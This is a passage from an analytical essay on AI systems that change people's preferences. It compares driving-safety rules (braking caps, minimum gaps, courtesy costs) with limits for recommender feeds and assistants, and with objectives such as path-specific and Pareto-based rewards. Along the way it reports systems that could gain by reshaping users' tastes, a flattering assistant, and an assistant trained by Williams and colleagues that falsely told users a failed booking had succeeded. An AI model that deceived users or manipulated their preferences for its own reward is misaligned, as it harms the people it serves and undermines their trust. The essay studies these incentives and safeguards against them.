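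A second objection is that nobody's preferences are free of outside influence, so it makes no sense to single out a feed. Colburn, in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), replies that only opponents of autonomy would define it as the absence of all influence. He objects to influences that stop people from deciding for themselves what is valuable, as hypnosis does. Pettigrew, in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), likewise argues that outside influence cannot be the fault, since it helped to form nearly everything we want. He considers instead how free the influence leaves people to make up their own minds, and whether they have what they need to do so, such as access to other ways of thinking.

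The third objection is surely right that giving someone a slightly different taste in music matters less than forcing them to brake dangerously. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar hold that manipulation is more serious when it is more successful, and when it leads to a much worse choice than the person would otherwise have made. By that measure, a new taste for jazz is trivial, but a tight merge is serious because it could kill someone. Changing a preference makes it harder to agree on how bad the result is, but this hardly matters with jazz, because little is at stake by anyone's standards. Alice's health, however, is at stake, and her earlier and later selves disagree about how much it matters.

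### Tests of acceptable change

If later satisfaction cannot justify a change of preference, another criterion must distinguish good changes from bad ones. Philosophers have proposed the person's endorsement of the change, the process that produced it, and agreement between the person's earlier and later selves.

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed the idea that a preference is a person's own if they endorse it on reflection, meaning that a second-order preference supports it. It is hard to decide when the person must endorse it. Pettigrew observes that if people need only endorse a preference while they have it, an addict may count as autonomous, but if they must have endorsed it beforehand, many people who become parents would not. Marilyn Friedman raised a different problem, which is that a second-order preference can seem less a person's own than the preference it opposes. In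 her example, a woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but wants to be a wife who has no such disobedient wishes.

Colburn therefore adds a condition on how preferences form. A preference lacks independence if it has a *covert* explanation, meaning one that could not be the explanation if the person knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people in the audience come to want some. They think they want it because it is delicious. If they learned that the frames were the only reason, they would have to either find a reason of their own or regard the desire as an unwanted craving. The fox's preference also has a covert explanation, since he can't think the grapes are sour while knowing that he thinks so only because he can't reach them. Someone who deliberately learns to enjoy what they can afford knows why they enjoy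 it, so their preference meets the condition.

In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, Colburn (2015) proposes that satisfying a preference makes a life go well only if the preference has no covert explanation. If he is right, satisfying a preference that was produced by covert influence does not benefit the person. But *Colburn on covert influences* (2011) disputes the starting point, arguing that he has not shown that anything is wrong with such preferences.

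Ammann's own test is how far the person determined the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. The jazz lover who went to concerts could have stopped at any time, while the cult member had much less chance to stop.

The simplest way to give both selves a say is to allow a change only if both would want it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit in which the two selves disagree. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but he would dislike the life once he had it. In Alice's case, only her later self approves of the change.

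Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, weighs the selves against each other instead. Suppose someone scores a life without children at 12 and life as a parent at 8. If they adopt, they will score parenthood at 128. With three-quarters of the weight on the present self, parenthood scores

0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38

Staying child-free scores 12, because the person's values would not change if they never adopted. A nudge towards adoption is legitimate if parenthood has the higher weighted score both before and after the adoption. It does here, provided that the person gives more weight to their new self once they have adopted.

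In another case, the person scores parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120, but after adopting would score them at only 12 and 8. Both selves prefer parenthood, so the nudge would pass a test that required only their agreement. But it fails Pettigrew's test, because parenthood's weighted score is 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, which is less than the 120 for staying child-free.

The method's result depends heavily on how strongly the later self feels. In the first case, the method favours adoption if the future self gets more than about 3 per cent of the weight. A system that could make people want something intensely enough might justify almost any change. Pettigrew partly guards against this by letting people give no weight to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent, and less weight to one they do not recognise as themselves. The method gives a sensible answer for Bob,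 whose feed could convert him to conspiracy theories. If he gives his converted self a quarter of the weight, showing him the posts scores 0.75 × (−100) + 0.25 × 100 = −50, compared with 10 for doing nothing.

### The tests applied to four systems

Suppose a music feed plays jazz to a listener who had no opinion of it, because jazz fans stay on the feed longer, and the listener comes to love jazz. In a second case, a school assigns an AI tutor to a reluctant student, who starts to enjoy mathematics after months of working on problems. In a third, a political feed changes Bob's political views. In a fourth, an assistant agrees with everything a user says, until the user prefers its company to that of frank friends they used to value.

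| | Endorsed afterwards | No covert explanation | Self-determined and open to correction | Both selves want it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music feed | Passes | Probably passes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Tutor | Passes | Passes | Unclear | Fails |
| Political feed | Passes | Depends on how it persuades | Probably fails | Fails |
| Flattering assistant | Passes | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |

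All four changes pass a test that requires only that the person endorse them afterwards, so the test does not distinguish the tutor from the political feed. Asking beforehand would not help much, because Bob and the reluctant student would both say no.

The music lover may find out that the feed played them jazz for commercial reasons and still love jazz, so the explanation for their taste need not be hidden. Ammann considers almost the same case and finds it neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The listener was fairly passive and the platform was pursuing its own interests, but what the platform did is far from what the cult did. The listener had no opinion of jazz beforehand, so it is unclear whether they would have wanted the change or merely not minded it.

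The user of the flattering assistant probably thinks they value it because it understands them. If they actually value it because it agrees with everything, learning this would undermine the preference in most people, though some might enjoy the agreement anyway. If the posts gave Bob arguments that he weighed for himself, he could know how he came to his views and still hold them. But if the feed selected whatever made him angry while he thought he was becoming better informed, he could not keep those views once he found out.

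The tests conflict most over the tutor, because many people would approve of the tutor's influence although the student neither chose it nor wanted to change. Pettigrew's essay for the Blog of the APA suggests a reason for this approval. He describes Holt, who never wanted children but has one because of unjust pressure from society and a partner. Caring for the child changes how Holt sees the work of a parent, and Holt comes to value it. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to a second child, the consent is fully effective, because the new preference came from close attention to parenting itself. The pressure was still wrong. The student's interest in mathematics also comes from attending to mathematics, and the tutor leaves the student free to find it dull.

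Tests of the process that changed a preference seem the most promising for AI systems, because they don't require favoring the person's earlier or later self. But whoever applies them has to know how the change happened, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

### Nudges that change people's ends

The standard defence of nudging avoids the question of which self to trust by claiming that nudges serve ends people already have. Someone who wants a long and healthy life may still take the cake when hungry, and a cafeteria that lists salad first helps them act on that goal. Pettigrew calls this *means paternalism*, as opposed to *ends paternalism*, which steers people towards goals that someone else thinks better than their own.

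Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, argues that the defence of nudges as leaving people better off by their own judgment works when people have clear preferences beforehand and the nudge helps them find what they want, or when they have a self-control problem that the nudge helps them overcome. The defence is questionable when people would be content with the results of several different nudges, or when the nudge itself produces the preference by which they later judge it.

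These cases can be hard to tell apart. Fabian and Dold cite researchers who recommended smaller cafeteria plates to correct a visual illusion that makes people take too much food, and who reported that customers were just as satisfied. But other researchers found that people use the size of a plate to judge how much it is normal to eat. If so, smaller plates may introduce a bias instead of removing one, and we cannot tell which has happened from the customers' satisfaction.

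The defence may be weakest where nudges are most effective, because the people being nudged may have no existing end for the nudge to serve. Pettigrew notes that in one study people favoured the first option they encountered when they had no strong preference beforehand. Hausman (2022) raises a broader objection in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*. Thaler and Sunstein judge a choice by the person's "purified" preferences, but behavioural economists have found that people have no stable ranking of their options to purify.

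Fabian and Dold try to save the defence by restricting it to *agentic preferences*, which are stable, reasonable, autonomous and connected with the person's well-being. People form these preferences by trying things and noticing how they feel. For example, someone who hopes to be an astronaut might keep skipping the gym without minding, love a course in astrochemistry, and learn that they would rather do research on the ground. A nudge could then serve that preference. Pettigrew would allow a nudge where someone has not yet decided how much weight to give their future selves, but only if there is strong evidence that they would have decided in the nudge's favour.

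Pettigrew thinks that without that evidence, the nudge is wrong because of who is doing it. He objects to a government, or any other actor with great power over people's lives, shaping what those people want, and compares this to party propaganda in schools. He does not base the objection on autonomy, because the person may endorse their new ends afterwards.

A platform that says its feed only helps people find what they like uses the means-and-ends defence. The defence fails if the feed changes what they like, and the platform can't easily justify that change as paternalism, since it usually chose the new tastes for its own benefit. The designers of a merging car can't use this defence, but they can appeal to the rules of the road, which don't depend on what the other driver comes to want.

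### Influence over whole populations

Pettigrew's worry about power is close to one that Benn and Lazar raise about *automated influence*, their term for using AI to collect and analyse people's data and target them with attempts to change their behaviour. The term covers advertising, search results and news feeds. Benn and Lazar doubt that most automated influence gravely wrongs individuals, because any one attempt will probably fail and often concerns something minor, such as which product to buy. They make an exception for people whose view of the world it has seriously distorted.

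The effect on a large group can still be serious. Suppose a feed has a 0.5 per cent chance of switching each voter from one party to the other. Among 10 million voters, about 50,000 switch, which changes the margin between the parties by 100,000 votes. Benn and Lazar call this *stochastic manipulation*.

Benn and Lazar argue that even the people who switch have a weaker complaint than someone whom a manipulator was almost certain to sway. If their complaint were just as strong, the 9,950,000 voters who did not switch would have nearly as strong a complaint too, because a failed attempt to manipulate someone is nearly as wrong as a successful one with the same chance of success. Benn and Lazar find that implausible. One could resist this argument by giving more weight to what happened to each person than to what the manipulator expected, but their main objection would remain, which is that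 a few people can sway a whole society without the authority to do so. Even ineffective influence does damage, because citizens who suspect that others are under someone's control stop trusting them to deliberate in good faith.

These objections also apply to steering. Messages that kept one party's supporters at home on election day would change only their actions. A company whose cars determined who gives way across a city would also have power that nobody voted to give it. But when the influence changes preferences, the lost-standard problem affects the public as a whole. Citizens hold powerful companies to account partly by voting for laws to restrain them. If a platform has changed what voters want, their satisfaction with the platform is poor evidence that it has used its power well.

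## Whether limits designed for driving would work for recommenders and assistants

Road regulators can limit how hard a self-driving car's merge makes another driver brake, and require it to leave a minimum amount of space, without asking whether that driver was happy with the merge. Engineers can also make the car's reward depend on how much it inconveniences other people. These limits all apply to steering a person's momentary actions, and the question is how much of each would work for a feed or an assistant.

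### Limits on forced braking

National road codes usually state this limit in words. Rule 133 of Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to make sure, before changing lanes, that they will not force another road user to change course or speed. Software also needs a number, and *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets one for systems that drive a car on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 kilometres per hour. The car must have a reason to change lanes, must indicate throughout, and should aim not to slow an approaching vehicle at all. If traffic prevents this and no more specific traffic rule applies, the lane change must not make the approaching vehicle decelerate at more than 3.0 metres per second squared, or about 11 kilometres per hour every second. When the car changes lanes to reach safety after a failure, it should aim to keep the other vehicle's deceleration below 3.7 metres per second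 squared.

The cap on braking sets a minimum gap. Suppose the automated car travels at 25 metres per second and a vehicle in the next lane approaches at 35. The regulation allows 0.4 seconds before the other driver starts braking, provided that the car has already tracked that vehicle for a second while moving sideways. The vehicle gets 4 metres closer in that time, and another 10²/(2 × 3) = 16.7 metres closer while it brakes at 3 m/s². The remaining gap must be at least 25 metres, the distance the automated car covers in one second. So the car needs a gap of about 46 metres when it starts to cross the line. If it has not tracked the vehicle for long enough, the allowance is 1.4 seconds and the gap is about 56 metres.

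This calculation uses speeds and distances but no reward function. It limits the braking that the merge requires, although a nervous driver may brake harder. The regulation would therefore rule out many tight merges, but a car could still single out cautious drivers if each merge stayed under the cap. The regulation also requires designers to aim for one continuous sideways movement, which discourages the nudges that Sadigh and colleagues' car used to probe drivers.

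The figure of 3.0 appears to be current. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks changes to the regulation, lists no later amendment that changes it. An amendment from June 2025 does limit lane changes to roads where the car can assess how fast other vehicles are approaching. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, apply the same lane-change limits. They also say that a turning or crossing car may not make traffic with priority brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, and they allow that traffic 1.5 seconds to react. A manufacturer may depart from these values if it documents its assumptions and shows that the vehicle is safe. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 without changing the figure.

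Newer rules rely less on fixed numbers. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. They require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as built around a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

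The draft also covered unreasonable disruption of traffic. In April 2026 the UK proposed guidance on this requirement, clarifying that a car may join from a slip road or wait at a turn even if other people have to adapt their speed (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). The UK evidently expected automated cars to steer other drivers' actions, and wanted the rule to apply only when they did so excessively.

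### Minimum distances

A safe distance leaves the other driver time to respond. At speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, United Nations rules set the gap an automated car must keep behind the vehicle in front. The gap rises from 2 metres at walking pace to 26.7 metres at 60 kilometres per hour. National rules apply at higher speeds.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and others at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, derives the distance from worst-case assumptions:

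d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and v_f the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to react and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder. The car in front may brake at up to B. If both travel at 25 metres per second, with ρ = 1, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8, the distance is 25 + 1 + 72.9 − 39.1, or about 60 metres. Under the model, a car that cuts in closer than this is responsible for the danger it creates.

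This formula leaves enough room for any physical behaviour within an assumed range. Like the cap on braking, it does not depend on what the other driver wants.

### Charging the car for the driver's loss

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, took a different approach. They noticed that cars planning with a model of the driver's response were becoming aggressive, cutting people off and inching into intersections. Their remedy adds a *courtesy term* to the cost that the car tries to minimise:

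C_R = C_self + λ · max{0, C_H − C_alt}

C_self covers the car's own objectives, such as safety and speed. C_H is the other driver's cost given what the car does, and C_alt is the lowest cost that driver could have had in some alternative situation. The weight λ determines how much the difference between C_H and C_alt affects the car's choices.

In the earlier merge example, the driver's cost is 2 if the car merges and 0 if it waits, so the courtesy term is 2. The car's cost is 5 if it waits and 2λ if it merges. The car will therefore merge if λ is below 2.5 and wait if λ is higher.

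The researchers tried three baselines for C_alt: the automated car is not on the road, it does whatever would help the human driver most, or it keeps doing what it was already doing. The choice made no difference in a simple lane change, because the human would have kept their speed under all three. It mattered when a human was turning right into the path of an automated car coming from the left. Under the third baseline, the car went first, because the human would have had to slow down for it anyway and so was no worse off. Under the other two, the car gave way, because the human could have turned at once.

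In the simulated lane changes, raising the courtesy weight λ made the car leave a larger gap, and the human braked less. When the human was going slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind instead of in front. In another scenario, a car with a high enough λ backed up to block a third vehicle so that the human could pass undisturbed. Sun and colleagues doubt that this would be practical on real roads. The maneuver also shows that courtesy towards one driver can hinder another.

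They then tested whether human drivers are courteous, using recordings of 153 lane changes on Interstate 80 in California. They fitted one cost function with the courtesy term and one without it to 100 of the recordings, and used each to predict the other 53. The predictions with the courtesy term were closer to what people had done. This is more convincing than a better fit to the first 100 would be, since an extra term nearly always improves that fit. But designers can't infer from this what λ ought to be, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, because we may not want a car to be as courteous as people actually are.

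Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, weighted the two rewards directly instead:

R_J = αR_R + (1 − α)R_H

R_R is the car's reward, R_H is the driver's, and α is a "selfishness factor" between 0 and 1. In an experiment, 21 people had to swap lanes with a simulated car before the road ran out. They merged significantly faster when α was 0.6 than when the car was completely selfish. The two methods therefore have similar aims in driving, but the difference between them becomes important when the other person's preferences can change.

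### Why these limits work on the road

A driver who has to brake does so within seconds, and sensors can record it. Engineers can also calculate what would have happened otherwise, because traffic follows fairly simple physics over a few seconds. This record and calculation are enough to apply the cap on braking and the minimum distance.

For the courtesy term, Sun and colleagues must also assume that the car knows the driver's cost function and that the car's actions don't change it. The second assumption is reasonable in a single merge, so there the car can reduce the penalty only by inconveniencing the driver less.

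### An item worth −2, then +3

Suppose a feed could show a user an item that is worth −2 to them before they have been exposed to it and +3 afterwards. Not seeing it is worth 0. A courtesy charge based on the user's current preferences is

before exposure: max{0, 0 − (−2)} = 2

after exposure: max{0, 0 − 3} = 0

The item is the same and the feed treats the user no better, yet the charge has disappeared.

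A system that plans ahead can take advantage of this. Suppose the platform earns 1 each time it shows the item, λ is 1, and a single exposure is enough to change the user's mind. The first showing earns 1 − 2 = −1, and every later one earns 1. Three showings earn a total of 1, so if the system's horizon is that long, it will show the item. The charge was meant to deter the system from imposing on the user, but here it applies only once, when the system changes what the user likes.

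Bansal and colleagues' weighted sum would do worse. With α at 0.5, the user's half of the total goes from −1 at the first showing to +1.5 at each later one, so the system would gain from converting the user even if the item earned the platform nothing. Sun and colleagues' formula avoids this because the max{0, …} gives the car no credit for leaving a driver better off than the baseline. They chose that form because people mind losses more than they value gains, but it would also be safer for a feed.

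The choice of baseline can also make matters worse. The third baseline is what the person would have had if the system had carried on as before. Once the feed has been showing the item every day and the user values it at +3, dropping it leaves them 3 worse off than that baseline. The courtesy charge would then be 3 for stopping and 0 for continuing, so it would discourage the system from reversing a change in the user's preference that the charge had failed to prevent.

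### Scoring by earlier preferences

Recording the user's preferences before the first exposure and continuing to use them closes the loophole. The item then stays at −2, the charge stays at 2, and the system loses 1 each time it shows the item, however long its horizon. The penalties on preference shift described earlier use the same idea, and also use a natural baseline.

But earlier preferences can also be the wrong ones to serve. Suppose a user once valued betting videos at +3 but has since given up gambling and now values them at −2. A penalty based on their earlier preferences would be zero for showing them a betting video. Designers could protect both this user and the one in the original example by calculating the penalty under earlier and current preferences and applying the higher one. However, this would also discourage the system from showing anything a person has only recently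 come to enjoy, including music they learned to love at a friend's house rather than through the feed.

A change in belief can also look like a change in preference. Someone who wrongly thinks they are allergic to peanuts might value a peanut recipe at −2, then at +3 once a doctor corrects them. These are the same numbers as in the original example, but here only a belief has changed. A system that scores by the earlier −2 would keep acting on the mistake. It would be better to combine the user's earlier preferences with their current information, but designers can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

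It is also unclear how early the record should be. A person who opens an account today has already spent years on other platforms, whose feeds may have done much to shape their "initial" preferences.

Using earlier preferences therefore seems most defensible as a warning sign. If an item scores badly by the earlier preferences and well by the current ones, it is worth finding out what changed. Treating the earlier score as a permanent penalty would block too many changes that people have good reason to want.

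### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

If preferences are so hard to score, regulators could try to limit what digital systems do, as they do with cars. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, attempts this. It bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

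The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban that same month. They apply the ban only to practices that meet all of its conditions, and they distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) is harder to check in advance than the cap on braking. An engineer can calculate whether a planned merge would demand more than 3.0 metres per second squared, and a merge that does is forbidden even if nobody gets hurt. A regulator applying Article 5(1)(a) has to judge what would count as impairing a decision, what the person would otherwise have decided, and how serious the harm is. For example, Williams and colleagues trained an assistant that told users a failed booking had succeeded. This is deceptive and could easily change what someone does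 next, but a missed restaurant reservation is hardly significant harm, so the ban might not cover it.

The rule is even harder to apply to a slow change of preference. The feed user who moved from cookery to politics made hundreds of small choices, and each may have been informed and in line with their tastes at the time. To show that they would otherwise have chosen differently, a regulator would need to know what their tastes would have become without the feed. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, and the ban covers effects as well as aims, so nobody has to have intended the distortion. A long campaign of deception could therefore fall under the ban, but gradual influence without any manipulative or deceptive technique probably would not.

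*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, made a similar criticism while the Act was still a draft. The draft banned only subliminal techniques, and the article cited a meta-analysis that found they had little effect. The final Act addresses that objection by also covering manipulative and deceptive techniques. It does less to address the article's main concern, that small changes in behaviour gradually change preferences.

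The article proposed that the list of harms include harm to people's time and autonomy. Lost time is at least measurable, but somebody has to decide whether an evening of political clips was lost, and a user who now loves politics will say it wasn't. Another proposal was to regulate experiments that materially alter people's behaviour without their informed consent. A regulator would then not need to prove that anyone's preferences had changed. But platforms run experiments constantly, so users might soon be accepting consent requests they don't read.

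### Limits that transfer

The driving limits that carry over best to recommenders and assistants are those that apply to a single observable act. Except for the courtesy charge, each limit below has a counterpart that an outsider could check without knowing anyone's preferences.

| Limit on the road | Possible counterpart | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum forced braking | A cap on notifications per day, or on the length of persuasive replies | Many permitted acts that add up |
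| Minimum distance | A pause before the next clip plays or before an assistant sends a message | A user whose new tastes lead them to say yes after the pause |
| Indicating throughout a lane change | A label on paid or sales-driven recommendations | Influence that works even on people who have read the label |
| Courtesy charge | A charge for showing users things they currently dislike | A change in what they dislike |

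There is some evidence for the first of these. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited language models to replies of roughly human length and speed, the models lost their advantage over debaters who had practised against them. The researchers did not need to know whether the models were changing beliefs or preferences. A cap on reply length would make assistants less useful to people who want long answers, so it would make more sense for political persuasion or sales than for homework help.

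A pause before sending would suit the people in Sharma and colleagues' study who sent messages Claude had drafted and then regretted it. They still held the standards by which they later judged the messages a mistake, and a little time might have been enough for them to apply those standards first. Labels look weaker, since telling people that advice came from an AI didn't reduce its effect on their judgement in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A car's indicator works largely because other drivers can respond to it, for example by slowing down or closing the gap.

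None of these caps limits how much effects can accumulate. A driver who brakes at 2.9 metres per second squared for a merging car can return to their original speed before the next merge, so a hundred merges are separate inconveniences, at least if they don't also change the driver. But changes in taste can build on one another. Suppose a regulator could somehow enforce a rule that no clip may raise a user's weight for a topic by more than 0.05. A feed could raise the user's politics weight by 0.02 per clip without ever breaking the rule, and after 100 clips the weight would have risen from 1 to 3.

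A limit on the total would have to cover months, and would need a comparison group to show how tastes develop without the feed. The new UN rules contain a comparable requirement, that manufacturers keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform on the road. Monitoring works for cars because people widely agree on what counts as a bad outcome. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, on which measurements give warning of danger. Using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the researchers found that the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A platform could track its users' tastes just as closely, but regulators would have to agree on which changes of taste are bad outcomes before anyone could calculate such a score.

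## Whether safeguards against preference change would work on the road

Designers can try to make sure that a system gains nothing by changing people's tastes, even if nobody can agree on which changes are bad. Farquhar and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2022. They had recommender systems in mind, among others, but the mathematics works for any variable, so engineers could build the same safeguard into a car.

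### Removing the gain from a change

The method uses the earlier division of the state into an ordinary part and a delicate part. Farquhar and colleagues describe delicate variables as *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for them, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate influence on them can easily do harm. The reward may be hard to specify because no ranking of the variable's possible values is defensible, or because designers don't trust themselves to write one down.

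The method also relies on the delicate variable being *stable*, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. Stability matters because the method removes a system's incentive to influence the delicate variable but doesn't prevent side effects.

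Designers choose a default action, such as doing nothing. To score some other action a, the software predicts the action's effects on the ordinary part of the state, but fills in the delicate part, Z, with the values it would have had under the default:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z_default)]

U is the system's total reward. Farquhar and colleagues call this a *path-specific objective* because it counts only the effects that reach the reward without passing through the delicate variable, Z. In a causal influence diagram, it removes the path from the decision to Z, which also removes the control incentive over Z.

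Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can barge the person into a river, which earns nothing but clears the way. An ordinary agent does this and earns 10. Designers could add a penalty of 11 for barging, which would lower the total to −1, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that this would work in such a simple case. The path-specific objective doesn't need the penalty. If the person's position is delicate, the objective scores the short path as though the person were still standing there, so barging gains nothing and the agent takes the long path.

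The agent can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path rather than helping. In one test, the agent had a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barged the person by accident and then took the clear path. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable.

They also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, where users become more interested in the topics they see. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the platform as ordinary, assuming that a platform may fairly earn loyalty through good service. Population-based training selected which recommenders to copy by scoring them as if users' interests had followed a default course. The researchers tried three defaults, in which interests stayed as they were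 at the start, changed as they would under random recommendations, or shifted slightly towards each user's favourite topic.

All three safeguards slowed the drift in users' interests, with little effect on accuracy or loyalty, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often. Removing the incentive to change users' interests could therefore protect those interests only partly in this simulation.

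### The merge under the same rule

The barging agent is more like the merging car than a feed, because the agent and the car both gain by getting someone out of the way. In the earlier merge example, the car scores −5 if it waits, 0 if it merges and the driver brakes, and −100 if it merges and the driver doesn't brake. Suppose waiting is the default action.

If designers treat the driver's speed as delicate, the software must assume that the driver will keep the speed they would have kept if the car had waited. Merging then scores −100 and waiting scores −5, so the car waits. If designers treat only the driver's weights as delicate, the software uses the weights the driver would have had anyway. These are 2 and 50 whatever the car does, so the software still predicts that the driver will brake, and the car merges as before.

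A safeguard copied directly from a feed would therefore do nothing about a forced brake. It can help on the road only if designers choose a different variable to protect, and other drivers' speed is a poor choice. Protecting it would make the car plan like older cars that treated other drivers as moving obstacles, so it might never get onto a busy motorway.

Protecting speed could also be dangerous. Suppose the gap is wide enough for the car to merge without anyone braking, but one driver in ten speeds up to close it when the car starts to move over. If merging scores 0 with the other nine and −100 with the tenth, its expected score is −10, which is worse than waiting. The path-specific objective ignores the speeding up because it would not have happened if the car had waited. It therefore scores merging at 0, and the car merges. Engineers would need a separate collision check that uses the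 car's actual prediction of how drivers respond.

A driver's speed doesn't fit the definition of a delicate variable very well. It is manipulable but not especially subtle, since the United Nations rule on lane changes already sets a numerical limit on how hard a car may make others brake. That rule can allow a gentle merge and forbid a violent one, whereas the path-specific objective gives the car no credit for any braking it causes, however gentle.

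For the feigned merge, designers might instead protect the driver's belief about what the car will do. With waiting as the default, the software would plan as if the driver expected the car to stay in its lane, so bluffing would gain nothing. But an honest indicator also works by changing what the driver expects, so it would gain nothing either. To favour honest signals, the software would have to plan as if the driver had an accurate belief about the car's plan. That belief would depend on the car's own action, which Farquhar and colleagues rule out because it would restore the incentive to influence the belief.

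### Penalties, bans and unanimous approval

A penalty on departures from natural preference change would also permit the merge, because the driver's weights are the same whether the car merges or waits. Designers could instead penalise changes in the driver's speed. If merging slows the driver from 30 to 25 metres per second and the car loses 2 points for each metre per second, the penalty is 10 points and the car waits. At half a point, the penalty is 2.5 and the car merges. This is much like the courtesy charge and, unlike the path-specific objective, it allows for degrees.

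However, penalizing departures from a forecast can give a system a reason to push people back toward the forecast. Suppose a company pays a penalty whenever a driver's probability of braking for its cars differs from a forecast of 0.90. A driving course makes one driver more confident, and the probability falls to 0.85. If repeated merges would make the driver timid again, the company could reduce its penalty by merging in front of them. A path-specific objective doesn't create this incentive, because it doesn't reward changing the protected variable in either direction.

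Scoring by a person's initial preferences can have a similar effect. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper returns to the kitchen in *Overcooked*, where a human who delivers an onion comes to like delivering onions more. Suppose the human starts out caring only about plates and is about to carry an onion to the pot. Delivering it would raise the team's score but make the human less interested in delivering plates. A robot that maximises reward by the human's initial preferences can therefore gain by blocking the human, even though scoring this way is meant to stop the robot from exploiting preference change.

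The paper compares eight objectives for systems that deal with people whose preferences can change. The objectives differ mainly in which of a person's evaluations they count. The table below applies them to a courteous car, which subtracts the driver's loss from its own reward.

The third column uses the merge example, in which the driver loses 2 by braking. In the last column, the car meets the same driver three times. The first merge makes the driver resigned to such treatment, so their loss from braking falls from 8 to 2. These numbers are invented. The car still loses 5 each time it waits.

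| Objective | How it evaluates the driver's loss | Single merge | Three encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By their weights at each encounter | Merges | Merges, for a loss of 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 instead of 15 |
| Final reward | By their weights at the end | Merges | Merges, for a loss of 6 instead of 15 |
| Initial reward | By their weights at the start | Merges | Waits, since merging would lose 24 |
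| Natural shifts reward | By the weights they would have had if the car had always waited | Merges | Waits, since merging would lose 24 |
| Constrained real-time reward | By their current weights, which the car must not change | Merges | Waits |
| Myopic reward | By their current weights, counting only this encounter | Merges | Waits, since merging would lose 8 now |
| Privileged reward | By one set of weights that designers consider correct | Merges, if these are the driver's own | Depends on the weights chosen |
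| ParetoUD | By every set of weights the driver could have, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Waits | Waits |

In a single merge, the first seven objectives agree because the driver has only one set of weights. Only ParetoUD prevents the merge, because the driver would rather the car waited. Carroll and colleagues designed the comparison for conflicts between a person's earlier and later selves, whereas a merge is a conflict between two people.

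The objectives favor different behavior once the driver can change. Under real-time or final reward, even a courteous car gains by wearing the driver down. The other objectives mostly prevent this, but Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The constrained objective, which effectively bans influencing how people evaluate things, made inaction the only optimal policy in most of their examples. If designers also banned influencing people's actions, a car could hardly drive in traffic, since slowing down also slows the car behind.

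Kanwal and Tran expect that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction too. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that when no action is unambiguously good, designers might reconsider whether to build the system. That standard seems too strict for driving, since most lane changes in dense traffic delay somebody a little. ParetoUD would still allow some steering of other drivers, such as backing up slightly at an intersection to let a human driver go first, because this leaves the human better off than if the car had done nothing.

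### Horizons of seconds and horizons of months

Carroll and colleagues find that shortening a system's planning horizon has mixed effects. It rules out influence that takes more steps than the system plans for, and it can remove the incentive for influence when the losses come early and the gains come late. But it can also make the system overlook the later losses from influence that brings immediate gains. Their example is clickbait, which increases engagement now but makes users trust the feed less later. A one-step system will choose it, while a system with a longer horizon may avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

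Forcing a driver to brake also benefits the car within seconds, by opening a gap. A planning horizon too short to include that benefit would make the car unsafe. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared takes 5 seconds and 75 metres to stop. If it planned only a second or two ahead, it would often start braking too late.

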